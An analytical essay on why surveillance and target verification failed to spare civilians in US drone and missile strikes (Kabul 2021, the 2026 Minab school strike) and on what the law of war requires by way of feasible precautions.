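In the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Josh Earnest, 4/23/2015* (2015), Earnest said the compound had been under surveillance for hundreds of hours, and almost continuously in the last days before the strike. The rules required "near certainty" that al-Qaeda leaders used the compound and that the strike would harm no civilians. The judgment about al-Qaeda was right, but the one about civilians was wrong. Good Morning America reported that an unnamed official told ABC News the hostages were probably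 "hidden and well concealed".

If so, extra hours would have made little difference. Captors have strong reasons to keep a hostage out of sight of drones, so the chance of seeing one might still have been close to zero on the tenth day. The surveillance would still have been good evidence about other people. Suppose there was a 50 per cent chance that an ordinary family lived in the compound, and that long surveillance had a 99 per cent chance of revealing one. Seeing no family would reduce that risk to about 1 per cent. If, separately, one such compound in 50 held a hidden prisoner, that risk would stay at 2 per cent, so after hundreds of hours the larger remaining risk would be to the people surveillance was worst at finding.

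One mistake does not prove that officials were wrong to claim near certainty, because even a judgment that is right 98 times in 100 will sometimes fail. Assessing the standard would require knowing how often such strikes killed unseen people, and this case shows how hard that was to discover. In the weeks after the strike, intelligence began to suggest that Weinstein was dead, but analysts did not at first connect his death with the attack. They reached high confidence that the strike had killed him only a few days before the announcement in April. Earnest said that an inspector general was reviewing the operation, but the public account of the surveillance comes from the government that carried out the strike.

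### Kabul, 29 August 2021

Three days after a suicide bomber killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at Kabul airport, a US drone fired a missile at a white Toyota Corolla in a courtyard about three kilometres away. The strike killed an aid worker named Zemari Ahmadi, two other men and seven children.

At a press briefing, U.S. Central Command (2021) said intelligence had warned that ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of ISIS, would use a white Corolla in its next attack. As many as six Reaper drones were watching a compound that the military linked to the group when Ahmadi's car stopped there at 8.52 a.m. The drones followed him for eight hours. General Kenneth McKenzie, the commander, said it "was not a rushed strike" and that the team was convinced the area was clear of civilians.

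By his own timeline, though, the car pulled into the courtyard at 4.51 p.m. and the missile struck at 4.53. The team had watched the car for eight hours but the courtyard for only about two minutes. The eight hours were relevant to whether the driver was a threat. To judge whether civilians were absent, the team had only those two minutes and whatever anyone already knew about the house. It was a home in a residential neighbourhood in the late afternoon, so even before anyone looked, there was a high chance that children were there.

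The team chose this moment partly to protect civilians. The car had stopped, and the missile's fuse was set to burst inside it. *Military Investigation Reveals How the U.S. Botched a Drone Strike in Kabul* (Khan, 2023) summarises the parts of Central Command's investigation that the New York Times obtained through a lawsuit. According to the investigation, the team also expected the courtyard's high walls to shield pedestrians on the street from the blast. But such walls can hide people from a camera looking down at an angle. The strike team reported two men, one in the car and one outside. When Central Command reviewed the video, it found that "a few partially obscured forms" had been briefly visible in the compound, but it did not say what had obscured them.

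The Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, led a second inquiry and interviewed 29 people, 22 of them directly involved. His full report is classified, but a public summary, *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021), said that the assessment of who was in the target area was inaccurate. He found no violation of law and blamed errors in execution, poor communication and confirmation bias. He recommended reviewing the procedures for checking whether civilians are present.

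Said told reporters that the video contained evidence of a child two minutes before the launch. Euronews' *Pentagon watchdog finds no misconduct in mistaken Afghan airstrike* (2021) reports that he called it "100% not obvious" and said that a viewer had to be looking for it. This is a fair warning against hindsight, but the team had spent eight hours looking for signs of a bomb, which raises the question of whether anyone was assigned to look for a child.

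Within 20 minutes of the strike, members of the team learned that analysts had seen possible civilian casualties in the video feeds. Within three hours, analysts had reviewed the footage frame by frame and concluded that three children were dead, according to Khan. So some of the evidence was in the recording, and the team would have been more likely to detect it with time to replay the video than by watching live. The team might have had that time. One witness told investigators that new intelligence had moved the expected airport attack to the next day, although the military still feared losing the car.

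A separate CIA drone did record children, possibly in the car, moments before impact. The military's investigation mentions a drone outside the military's control but not what it observed. Its recommendations include better coordination. It is unclear whether a warning could have arrived in time, since the missile may already have been in flight. A second view from another angle helps only if its operators can reach the person firing the missile before launch.

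The same video also misled the team about the target. Analysts thought a package held explosives because of its size and how carefully someone loaded it, and they thought Ahmadi's winding route was an attempt to avoid cameras. The Times found that he had spent the day collecting a laptop, driving colleagues and filling canisters with water for his family. One official thought a man who shut the gate behind the car was part of the plot. People carry water and close gates whether or not they are planning an attack, so each observation should have been treated as very weak evidence.

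Micah Zenko, a political scientist who studies the drone programme, thought that warnings of another attack had primed everyone to look for a car bomb. He told The Intercept (*No Accountability in Military Probe of Kabul Drone Strike*, 2021) that such failures are almost always failures of intelligence assessment, and that inquiries had made similar recommendations many times before. Said accepted that stress had contributed, but thought it unfair to judge the team without considering the threat it faced. Both, though, describe people who saw a real scene through a false expectation. A sharper picture would have corrected that only if it had shown something they couldn't reconcile with the expectation, such as a child.

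### Al-Zawahiri on the balcony

McKenzie told reporters that later strikes in Afghanistan would allow more time to study a target's pattern of life. Eleven months after Ahmadi's death, the United States killed al-Qaeda's leader, Ayman al-Zawahiri, in the same city. Officials credit long observation with sparing the family who lived with him.

The main account is the White House's *Background Press Call by a Senior Administration Official* (2022), in which an unnamed official briefed journalists. Intelligence agencies first learned that al-Zawahiri's wife, daughter and grandchildren had moved to a house in Kabul. Over several months, they used multiple independent sources to identify him there and learn who else was present and what they did. He never seemed to leave, but often spent long periods on a balcony.

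They also studied how the house was built and brought a model of it to the White House. President Biden asked about the rooms behind the third-floor windows. On 31 July 2022, at 6.18 a.m., a drone fired two Hellfire missiles at al-Zawahiri on the balcony. The official said that the strike killed only al-Zawahiri and that his relatives, who were in other parts of the house, were unharmed.

The planners assumed that the family was home and tried to establish only that no one but al-Zawahiri was where the missiles would kill. That area was much smaller than the whole house, and the balcony was open to view. The observers also had months to learn the household's habits. An officer with a phone signal and a bomb that flattens the building has none of these advantages.

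The evidence that it worked comes from the American government. The official said an "independent team" had reviewed the intelligence after the strike and concluded with high confidence that only al-Zawahiri died, but did not say who was on the team. No American personnel were on the ground in Kabul. Members of the Haqqani network, a powerful faction of the Taliban, restricted access to the house for hours and moved the family away. When a journalist raised Afghan reports that the strike had also killed relatives of the network's leader, the official said there was no reason to believe them.

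The account may well be right, because firing two small missiles at a man visible on a balcony is much less likely to kill unseen people than destroying a compound. But the official spoke less than two days after the strike. In 2015 the government took about three months to conclude that its missiles had killed two people whom hundreds of hours of surveillance had missed.

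## Would a current picture have stopped the Minab school strike?

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, American missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. By most accounts, the planners did not know what the building was, because a target database still listed it as a military site years after it had become a school. This differed from the strikes in Mosul and Kabul, where observers had watched a building and missed the people inside.

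Counts of the dead differ. DeCamp's *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (2026) reports the most detailed one, which the prosecutor in Minab gave in early April. It lists 156 dead: 120 pupils, 26 women teachers, seven parents, a teacher's unborn child, a school bus driver and a technician from a nearby clinic. WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026) gives a count of at least 156 from Drop Site News, an investigative outlet that interviewed parents, teachers and rescuers. Drop Site may have taken that total from the prosecutor. The Los Angeles Times gives more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children.

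Some Iranian figures were higher. In March, the Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) cited state media as reporting at least 175 dead. Cohen, in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence*, cites state media as reporting that 168 children and 14 adults died. Air Force Times, citing UN and Iranian officials, gives a total of at least 168 dead, so someone may have mistaken a total for a count of children. Outsiders have struggled to check these figures. Amnesty International, for example, could not speak directly to witnesses or families because the Iranian authorities had shut down the internet.

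The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible for the strike. The US government has still not publicly accepted this finding. President Trump at first blamed Iran. In July he said old intelligence or an American mistake was "possible", but doubted there could be a conclusive report. A senior administration official told the Los Angeles Times that the United States does not target civilians. Israel says it had no role. United Nations investigators have found reasonable grounds to call the strike a war crime (see the next section).

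### The file and the ground

The Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) keeps a database of thousands of possible targets. Each entry has an agency that is supposed to keep it up to date. A person familiar with the process told the Washington Post that responsibility for the Minab entry probably lay with either the DIA or the intelligence staff of Central Command (Centcom), which ran the American side of the war.

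According to people briefed on the preliminary findings, the DIA had coded the school building as a military target, and Centcom officers worked out the strike coordinates from the agency's data. Accounts differ on the kind of target. One person told the Post that the military had identified the building as a factory. Another knew of an arms depot target in the same area but didn't know whether the planners had confused the two. Officials involved in the full inquiry later told the Los Angeles Times that the site was still classed as a Revolutionary Guard facility. The later account is probably the best, because the Post's sources spoke within two weeks of the strike, when the inquiry had barely begun. If it is right, the missiles hit the building the planners had chosen, and the mistake was in how that building was recorded.

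The entry was probably once correct, since the building used to be part of a Revolutionary Guard naval base. The table compares what happened there with what American records reportedly showed. The newspapers' readings of the satellite images differ by a year or two on some dates.

| Period | At the site | In American records |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 to 2017 | Walls cut the building off from the base, watchtowers disappear, public entrances open | The entry stays military |
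| 2017 to 2018 | A play area, a football pitch and brightly painted walls are visible | The entry stays military |
| 2019 | The building is a school | An analyst notes changes in a separate system; the entry stays military |
| 2022 | New walls separate a clinic from the buildings around it | The entry stays military |
| February 2026 | The school is open | The entry is still military, and the site appears among the first day's recommended targets |

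The school could be found online, without satellite imagery. Reuters found that it had its own website and was active on social media, and Air Force Times repeated this. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* adds, also from Reuters, that the school turned up in a scan of Iranian business listings.

### How the entry survived

The best chance to correct the record came in 2019, when an analyst noticed that the site had changed. The analyst logged this in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database, so the remarks did not reach the people choosing targets. It is unclear how explicit the remarks were. The Los Angeles Times says they were about modifications to the site, while The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* calls them, in its headline, a note saying that the site was a school. A note that mentioned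 only a new wall and a separate entrance would have been much easier to overlook than one saying that the site was now a school.

The Decoder also reports that the military reviewed the building several times without anyone updating the database. In a letter to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, Senator Tim Kaine (2026) complained that the school "continued to be revalidated" as a target, and asked how analysts could report such concerns. Neither account explains what a review involved. If the reviewers only reread the entry, each review was a repeat check with a likelihood ratio of 1 and added no evidence. The danger is that each one would still have put a newer date on the file.

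When the DIA's data is old, officers are expected to verify it with images or data from a separate source, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which supplies the Pentagon's satellite imagery, according to the New York Times. Officials told the paper in March that it was still unclear why nobody had double-checked the old entry.

A newer picture may not have been all that the planners lacked. According to The Decoder, citing the New York Times, the imagery they used was seven years old. That would date it to about 2019, when the wall had been up for years, and a 2018 image already showed the pitch and the play markings. Unless the planners' image was too coarse or cropped too tightly, it showed evidence that this was a school. Perhaps they used it only to confirm that a building stood at the coordinates, and so had no reason to mention a playground even if they saw one.

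The age of the material should have caused concern anyway. The Joint Chiefs' 2015 instruction required analysts to warn the commander when material was more than 90 days old, and this material was seven years old, about 28 times that limit. It is unclear whether the rule still applied in 2026, but Cohen's CNN report describes similar warnings. Its sources said that databases carried warnings that intelligence on possible targets in Iran was severely out of date, and that senior commanders bypassed them and approved strikes, including the one that hit the school. Two of the sources said the commanders did this for "expediency", as they rushed to supply targets at the start of the war.

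This is the most serious allegation about the strike because, if true, someone chose to go ahead without the missing check. It also rests on the accounts of very few people. A warning that a file is old is less alarming than a warning that the building is a school, and the commanders may have seen old-file warnings many times on files that turned out to be correct.

### What staff expected of Maven

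The order for the opening attack left little time for checking. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls this a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven, the Palantir software that brings intelligence together for commanders. The Washington Post reported that Maven suggested targets for the war, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance.

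Nobody has shown that Maven introduced the error. The entry was wrong before the military used the software in this way, and a former senior defence official told the Post that he would be surprised if the site had not already been on a target list. Officials told the New York Times in March that the cause was probably ordinary human error rather than new technology. Semafor's sources also blamed people instead of AI. Its article points out that AI mostly helps the military find unknown or moving targets, while the Minab compound was a fixed site that the military had identified long before.

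The officials who described the full inquiry to the Los Angeles Times attributed a larger, indirect role to Maven. They said some Centcom staff relied on it too much. Those staff expected it to flag stale intelligence, and it is not clear why. Palantir still says it is not responsible for the data or for finding faults in it. Two people familiar with its Pentagon contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the data, but said users often understand such tools differently from how the contract describes them.

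Both sides could be right. A program can do everything its contract requires and still make people less careful, if entries that have passed through it look as though they have been checked. The officials' account and CNN's are harder to reconcile. If the databases already contained warnings, staff had less need for Maven to produce them. Perhaps the warnings never appeared on the screens most staff used, or perhaps junior staff trusted the software while senior commanders overrode the warnings. The published evidence doesn't settle this.

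In 1999, during the Kosovo war, military planners similarly assumed that the CIA had verified a target in Belgrade. The CIA had used outdated maps and told the US military that the building was the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. It was the Chinese embassy, and the strike killed three Chinese citizens. A new aerial photograph might not have revealed the mistake, because an embassy can look much like any other office building from above, while a school with markings painted on its playground is easier to recognise.

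### The unpublished report

The Pentagon's full investigation began in March. According to Cohen, an officer from outside Centcom submitted the findings in April, and Centcom has held them since. Cohen's sources said nobody had ordered the usual third stage of damage assessment, in which analysts, typically from the DIA, review all the relevant imagery and intelligence. A US official replied that the investigation was meant to replace that stage, and said the delay was due to the need to examine failures going back years.

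In October, *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, a Bloomberg story carried by The Straits Times, cited people familiar with the matter who said that top officials intended to withhold the report until after the 3 November elections at the earliest. The Pentagon said only that the investigation was continuing. Both houses of Congress were considering provisions that would force it to hand over the report. On 22 November, 72news.ru (2026), a Russian regional site relaying an article in The Atlantic, wrote that the causes of the strike had still not been given. No news of a release had appeared by early December. Yeni Şafak's *US Army major files whistleblower complaint over Iran strike that killed six* reports that Democrats are preparing wide-ranging investigations of the war for January, when they take control of Congress.

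Almost everything known so far about why the strike happened comes from unnamed officials. That includes the 2019 note, the age of the planners' imagery, the bypassed warnings and the trust in Maven. The outlets may also share some sources, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The condition of the site is much better established, because several newsrooms and Amnesty International examined satellite images and the school's website was public.

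### What a newer picture would have shown

A recent image would very probably have exposed the mistake to an analyst asked to identify the building. Suppose she starts out 95 per cent sure that the database entry is right and the site is military, which is odds of 19 to 1. Querying the database again leaves her at 95 per cent. She then sees a football pitch in the image. If 70 per cent of schools and 20 per cent of small military sites have one, a pitch is 3.5 times as likely at a school, and her confidence that the site is military falls only to 84 per cent.

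The other features are harder to explain if the site is military. If a pitch, play markings, painted walls and separate public entrances appear together at 60 per cent of schools but only 1 per cent of military sites, the ratio becomes 60 and her confidence in the entry falls to 24 per cent. These numbers are invented, but the conclusion doesn't depend on their exact values. She would have good reason to stop and look the place up, and the website would probably have settled the question in minutes.

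The image would not have needed to be very current, because buildings change slowly. Any clear picture from 2018 onwards could have revealed the school. In the strikes on homes in Gaza, by contrast, an observation could be useless after seven hours. Even if the last days of February were rushed, the planners had time to look earlier, because the pitch had been visible for at least seven years.

A current picture would probably not have shown that pupils were inside. A satellite photographed the site that morning, about 15 minutes before the school was hit, going by the provincial governor's time of 10.45. The Washington Post used the image to show that the complex was still undamaged, but the image could not have shown pupils indoors. If pupils spend half an hour of a five-hour school day outdoors, a single image has about a one in ten chance of catching them there. An analyst who thought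 there was a 90 per cent chance that the building was full should lower that only to 89 per cent after seeing an empty yard.

An analyst would have learned more from the day and time than from a current picture. Saturday is a school day in Iran, and Human Rights Watch (2026) has asked whether those responsible should have known that the school would be full before midday. Orenstein (2026), in *When Intelligence Fails*, puts the number of pupils present at between 170 and 264. An analyst who knows that the building is a school can expect hundreds of children there on a Saturday morning without seeing any of them.

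Only a picture taken on the day of the strike could have shown parents outside the school. Abdollah Karyanipak told the Post that the school phoned at about 11.10 and asked him to collect his two sons, aged 7 and 8. He said he arrived at about 11.20 and was waiting at the front door when the first missile hit. Both boys died. His times are at least half an hour later than the governor's, and a local media organisation with ties to the government was present when he spoke to the Post. If he is right, adults were gathering outside in the last minutes before the strike, where they might have been visible to a drone.

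By then a warning might have come too late. A Tomahawk flies at roughly 880 kilometres an hour, so one fired from 500 kilometres away arrives in about 34 minutes. Operators can redirect newer versions in flight, but someone would have had to recognise the problem and report it in that time. The practical time for a fresh look was before the site went on the first day's list.

Officials who describe the strike as a mistake imply that commanders would have removed the school from the target list if they had seen a current picture. In March, Hegseth alleged that Iran was firing missiles from schools, and when the Post asked for more, his office referred reporters back to that remark. But nothing in the officials' accounts suggests that anyone chose this building because they believed missiles were being fired from it. CNN's report that commanders went ahead despite warnings about old intelligence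 is more worrying. A picture of a playground would have been harder to dismiss than a warning that the intelligence was old, provided that the picture reached them.

Taking the school off the target list would very likely have left the pupils in much less danger, but it would not have made them safe. The naval base, less than 100 yards away, was still a target, and attacking it during lessons would have put them at risk from blast or a stray missile. Planners who knew about the school could have hit the base at night, although that might have meant giving up surprise.

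Civilian-harm specialists, whose numbers Hegseth had cut, also did not review the site before the strike. Such reviews were routine but not mandatory, and they include mapping the civilian surroundings and assessing who is likely to be present. The Los Angeles Times calls it unclear whether a review would have been enough to raise questions about Minab. That caution is reasonable, because a reviewer who started from the database entry could have mapped the surroundings without questioning whether the building was military. A reviewer who started from a local map or a list of schools would have been much more likely to question it. Allam (2026), in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, reports that current and former officials believe the scrapped programme would almost certainly have reduced civilian harm over the previous year, but their claim covers American operations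 in general.

### Software that rereads the file

After the strike, Palantir added a feature to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind a target. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that the feature looks for anything that would disqualify the target and flags inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. The person also said it has already caught some anomalies. There is no public figure for how many it has caught or missed.

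Using software to check existing records is not a fresh look at the site, but it can be better than a repeat check if it compares records that nobody had compared before. In Minab, the useful evidence already existed in the 2019 note and, apparently, in the old imagery. Software with access to both might have flagged that they contradicted the entry. Without that access, it would have had only the wrong entry to check, and that entry was internally consistent. The note was in an unconnected system, so connecting the two systems might have helped more than better software.

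The feature cannot detect a change that nobody has recorded. If a barracks became a school last autumn and the newest image is from the spring before, every record will still list it as a barracks. The software can at most flag that the records are old and that someone should look again.

People would then have to act on that advice, and they would usually find nothing wrong. Suppose 300 of 1,000 targets carry a warning about old intelligence, and five of the 300 are no longer military sites. A commander who has 12 of the 300 checked has about a four in five chance of finding no mistakes. If he finds none and is in a hurry, he might conclude that the warnings are a formality and approve the other 288, which would still include all five.

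## Does the law of war require a fresh look?

No treaty expressly requires an attacker to look at a site before bombing it. The nearest rule is Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. It requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective. The article doesn't specify any source of information, so whether an officer has to send a drone depends on what "feasible" means and which facts she has to verify.

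### What the attacker has to verify

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) publishes the official text in its booklet *Protocols Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* (2010). The table matches the main duties to the claims behind a strike.

| Provision | What it requires | Claim it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Article 57(2)(a)(i) | Do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective | Lawful target and, for a strike on a home, target presence |
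| Article 57(2)(a)(ii) | Take all feasible precautions, when choosing weapons and methods, to avoid or at least minimise civilian harm | Civilian absence |
| Article 57(2)(a)(iii) | Refrain from an attack expected to cause excessive civilian harm | Civilian absence |

A family home is a civilian object, and in the running example only the man's presence gives the officer a lawful reason to bomb it. Her duty to verify the target should therefore include checking that he is there. The Protocol also requires her to minimise harm to his children, and to refrain from the strike if that harm would be excessive, but it uses the word "verify" only for the target. Rule 18 of the ICRC's 2005 study of customary law closes this gap by requiring attackers to do everything feasible to assess whether the civilian harm would be excessive. That is a sensible reading of the Protocol, because an officer can't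 minimise harm to people she hasn't tried to find.

A rule that states generally follow and accept as law becomes customary law, which binds even states that have not joined a treaty containing it. This matters here because Israel never signed the Protocol, and the United States signed but never ratified it. Diakonia's *IHL principle of precautions in attack*, a guide from a Swedish aid organisation, describes the central duties as clearly established under Rule 15 of the ICRC's study. (IHL, or international humanitarian law, is another name for the law of war.) The idea is older than the Protocol. A 1907 convention required a naval commander who had to fire at once on military targets in an undefended port to take "all due measures" to limit harm to the town. The United States has criticised how the ICRC identified its customary rules, but it accepts that it must take feasible precautions.

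### What "feasible" means

States usually define feasible precautions as those that are "practicable or practically possible" given all the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. A 1980 treaty on incendiary weapons uses this definition, and several states adopted similar wording when they joined the Protocol. Under this definition, a step can be physically possible and still not feasible. If the only drone in range is protecting a patrol under fire, the officer could redirect it to the house, but she would have a good argument that the law doesn't require her to. She would have almost no argument for leaving it where it was if it were circling nearby with no urgent task.

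The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual*, as revised in 2023, recognises a duty to take feasible precautions to verify that targets are military objectives. It also lets a commander decide that a precaution is not feasible because it would put the mission or his own forces at greater risk.

Just Security's *Lies, Damned Lies, and Statistics*, an article on the legality of Israel's sector model, compares the American and Israeli definitions with the Protocol's. Neither includes the word "all" before "feasible precautions", or the Protocol's duty to take "constant care" to spare civilians. If an officer could query the phone again, send a drone and choose a smaller bomb, a duty to take all feasible precautions would require every one of these steps that is feasible. Leaving out "all" gives more room to argue that one or two are enough. The ICRC considers both missing phrases customary law and binding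 on the two countries anyway.

According to the article, both countries also treat precautions as part of the proportionality analysis. Under the Protocol, the duties are separate. An officer who expects a strike to kill two civilians breaks the rule on precautions if she skips an easy step that would have spared them, even if two deaths would not be excessive.

### The argument that Israel had to look

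A Just Security article argues that a fresh look was feasible before most strikes on homes in Gaza, so the general practice of not looking was unlawful. Gaza is about 25 miles long and at most 7.5 miles wide. The article describes dozens of drones and high-resolution border cameras watching its cities day and night, and claims that the military could observe any building within minutes or even seconds. It accepts that an emergency might occasionally leave no time to look. But the duty applies to each strike, so the article concludes that the military cannot lawfully give blanket permission to bomb without considering information that officers could reasonably obtain.

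The strength of this argument depends on how long a look has to last. Suppose a force plans to bomb 100 houses in an eight-hour night. Ten minutes of video of each house takes about 17 drone-hours, which two or three drones could provide. Watching every house all night takes 800 drone-hours, or 100 drones, probably more than Israel had available. So at that rate of bombing, a short look at each house was probably feasible, but a long watch probably was not.

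A short look that finds nobody is only weak evidence that a house is empty. Still, short looks revealed civilians in 270 of the 1,000 family homes in the earlier example, and an officer who skipped this check would not have known about those civilians.

The article cites three authorities, which support different parts of its case. In 2000, a committee advised the prosecutor of the UN war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia on whether to investigate NATO's 1999 bombing. According to the article, the committee concluded that commanders must "set up an effective intelligence gathering system". It also expected them to direct their forces to use available technical means to identify targets. When a drone is available, that comes close to requiring a fresh look.

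But in the same passage of its report, the committee gives commanders and aircrews some discretion over which resources to use. It adds that if precautions work in a very high percentage of cases, a few failures do not prove them inadequate. The Israeli military would struggle to show such a success rate for strikes on low-ranking men, because it had reportedly stopped checking who died in them. The committee was not a court, and it recommended no investigation of any NATO strike.

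The article quotes a 2006 judgment in which Israel's Supreme Court allowed some targeted killings but demanded information that "has been most thoroughly verified". That demand concerns the identity and activity of the person the army wants to kill. It is a strong argument against approving a man as a target after a 20-second check of his voice, but it doesn't cover how to count the people in his house. The court dealt with bystanders under proportionality, where it contrasted shooting a sniper on his porch, at some risk to a passer-by, with bombing his building from the air and harming scores of residents.

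The closest precedent on bystanders comes from an Israeli government commission. In July 2002, Israel dropped a one-tonne bomb on a house in Gaza City to kill Salah Shehadeh, a Hamas leader. The bomb also killed 14 bystanders, by Just Security's count. The commission stressed the need for "positive" intelligence about civilians near a target, presumably meaning evidence of who was there rather than a lack of reports about them. It concluded that the attack might not have gone ahead if planners had put proper resources into examining the likely collateral damage. More than a decade before the sector model, an Israeli body had therefore identified the problem with assuming, without checking, that civilians are absent. But the commission found an intelligence failure, not a crime, so its report is better evidence of what a careful military should do than of what a court would punish.

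Just Security also argues that Israel broke the law by ignoring warnings about the model and seldom counting the dead afterwards. It concedes that no treaty expressly requires reviews after strikes. Eighty-eight states have endorsed a non-binding declaration on explosive weapons that encourages them to record civilian casualties. The article relies instead on the duty of constant care, and argues that a review is feasible because it doesn't have to be finished before a bomb falls. This argument may be easier to defend than the one about drones, because a shortage of time is a much weaker excuse after a strike, although reaching the rubble may still be dangerous.

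### The case for leaving it to the commander

Just Security notes that the Israeli military has not explicitly addressed the model's legality. The publication expects the military to argue that better intelligence was not feasible early in the war, that an estimate was better than no information, and that Hamas's use of human shields made precautions harder. There is a serious case for each argument.

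If a crew is about to launch a rocket from a courtyard, waiting ten minutes for a drone could mean deaths where the rocket lands. Getting close enough to see can also endanger the people looking. In April 1999, NATO pilots attacked what they took for a military convoy near Djakovica, in Kosovo. The vehicles were carrying refugees, and about 70 people died. The pilots had flown at about 15,000 feet to stay above air defences. The committee accepted that flying at that height was lawful, even though it made civilian vehicles hard to tell from military ones. It noted that the crews stopped the attack once they realised civilians were there, and it did not think the pilots or their commanders had been reckless enough to face charges.

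A drone watching one house can't help anyone else who needs it, including troops under fire and civilians near a more dangerous target. A judge who examines one strike years later knows about the house where people died, but may not know where else the commander needed the drone. This is a good reason to leave the commander some discretion.

Courts also try not to judge commanders by what emerged later. Lothar Rendulic, a German general, devastated northern Norway because he expected a Soviet advance that never came. In 1948, an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him on this charge because he could honestly have thought the destruction necessary, given what he knew at the time.

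The Israeli military is right that a commander should be judged on the information available before the strike. This standard protects a commander who makes a reasonable judgment and turns out to be wrong, but it does not excuse ignorance that a feasible check would have removed. When Britain ratified the Protocol, it declared that commanders have to decide on the information "reasonably available" to them. What an idle drone could show in ten minutes is reasonably available, even if the commander has not yet asked for it.

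*The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL* gives another reason to examine how the commander reached his belief. It warns that people who don't understand the weaknesses of intelligence analysis may rely too heavily on vague or incorrect reports, and then fail to take steps that could reduce the errors. A commander would make this mistake if he counted eight answers from one informant as eight separate confirmations.

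The law also sets no percentage of certainty that an officer must reach. In *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, Schmitt and Schauss (2019) argue against treating the required certainty as a fixed threshold, partly because militaries do not choose targets that way. Without one, an officer can act on weaker evidence to stop a rocket launch than to bomb a sleeping junior fighter. This helps the defence in emergencies but makes planned strikes on low-ranking men harder to justify.

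The claim that an estimate is better than nothing is true within limits. According to Just Security, Allied mathematicians in the Second World War used the serial numbers of captured and damaged tanks to estimate that Germany was making 246 a month. Traditional intelligence had suggested 1,400, and German records later showed 245. But the mathematicians were estimating a national total, and nobody used their figure to decide whether a tank was in a particular barn. The sector model made that kind of inference when it produced a number for a single house. Such an estimate may still be the best evidence available when no look is possible, but it does not remove the duty to look when looking is feasible.

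Human shields can make it harder to tell who is a civilian and where it is safe to strike. But under Article 51 of the Protocol, one side's violations do not release the other from its duty to take precautions. If Hamas fighters sleep among families, an officer has more reason to expect children in the house, and so more reason to look.

Much of the disagreement is about whether an attacker can justify checking less by citing a shortage of time or surveillance that it created. The Israeli military could no longer watch every target's home once it had tens of thousands of men on its list, and the pace of the opening attack on Iran left American staff little time to check. If the attacker's own schedule always counts as a limit on what is feasible, a military can escape the duty to check by attacking faster. But judges would in effect decide how fast an army may fight if the schedule never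 counted, which few states would accept.

A better question is what set the deadline. An officer targeting a rocket crew has to decide within minutes, but there is no such rush to strike a building that has stood in the same place for years. A planner may still have military reasons, such as surprise, for hitting many buildings at once. Those reasons may excuse not checking a building on the first night of a war, but they don't excuse failing to check it in the months before.

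### Hanan v. Germany

The European Court of Human Rights heard a case over the Kunduz strike from a father who complained that Germany had failed to investigate his sons' deaths properly. In February 2021 the judges unanimously found that the investigation had been adequate. The case is sometimes taken as a ruling on whether a commander may rely on one informant, but the judges considered only the investigation.

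The German investigation depended mainly on what Colonel Klein believed. Under German law, a disproportionate attack is a war crime only if the attacker expects with certainty that the civilian harm will be excessive. The federal prosecutor accepted that Klein was convinced only insurgents were there, and closed the case in April 2010. The seven further calls to the informant support that conclusion, because a man who didn't care about civilians is unlikely to have kept asking about them.

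The German Federal Court of Justice came closer to the question of precautions in 2016, when it rejected a claim for compensation. It held that the ordinary law on state liability does not cover combat abroad. It added that Klein had not breached his duties in any case, because he had used the sources available to him and could not have recognised that civilians were present.

This supports a commander who has one informant, a video that seems to match his report, and a real fear that the target is about to move. It gives much less support to an officer who has a drone available and until morning to decide. Even in Klein's case, the low pass that the pilots suggested and he refused is hard to dismiss as a precaution. It was physically possible and would probably have saved many of the villagers, but it would also have let the insurgents escape. Whether it was legally feasible depends on how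 much weight a commander may give to killing the fighters as well as destroying the tankers.

### The UN mission on Minab

In September 2026, a UN fact-finding mission concluded that the United States "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" that the Minab school was a military objective (Lotz, 2026, *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes*). The mission is a panel of independent experts that the UN Human Rights Council created in 2022 to investigate Iran.

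The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, a Reuters report, reports that the mission said the United States had relied on inadequately verified intelligence that suggested a senior Iranian commander was at the site. The mission found that the school was clearly identifiable and saw no evidence of military use. It considered the failure worse than negligence because, in its view, the United States knew of a substantial risk that the building was civilian and acted recklessly. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* adds that the experts ruled out a stray missile or damage from the attack on the nearby base as explanations.

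The unnamed officials blame an old database entry and do not mention the intelligence about a commander. Both accounts could be true if the entry identified the building as military and a later report placed the commander there. American planners would then have needed to check whether the commander was present as well as how the building was used. But the U.N. fact-finding mission worked without American evidence. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that the mission wrote to Washington three times and received no reply.

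Failing to verify a target breaches the law of war, but it is not automatically a war crime. The mission went further and found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. Lawyers could dispute that classification. An indiscriminate attack usually means one that the attacker does not aim at a specific military objective, such as the shelling of a whole town. At Minab, the missiles hit the building that the planners had chosen. The mission seems to think that striking a building without properly checking whether it is military can be just as indiscriminate. The Protocol's list of grave breaches also requires more than recklessness, since the attacker must know that the attack will cause excessive civilian harm.

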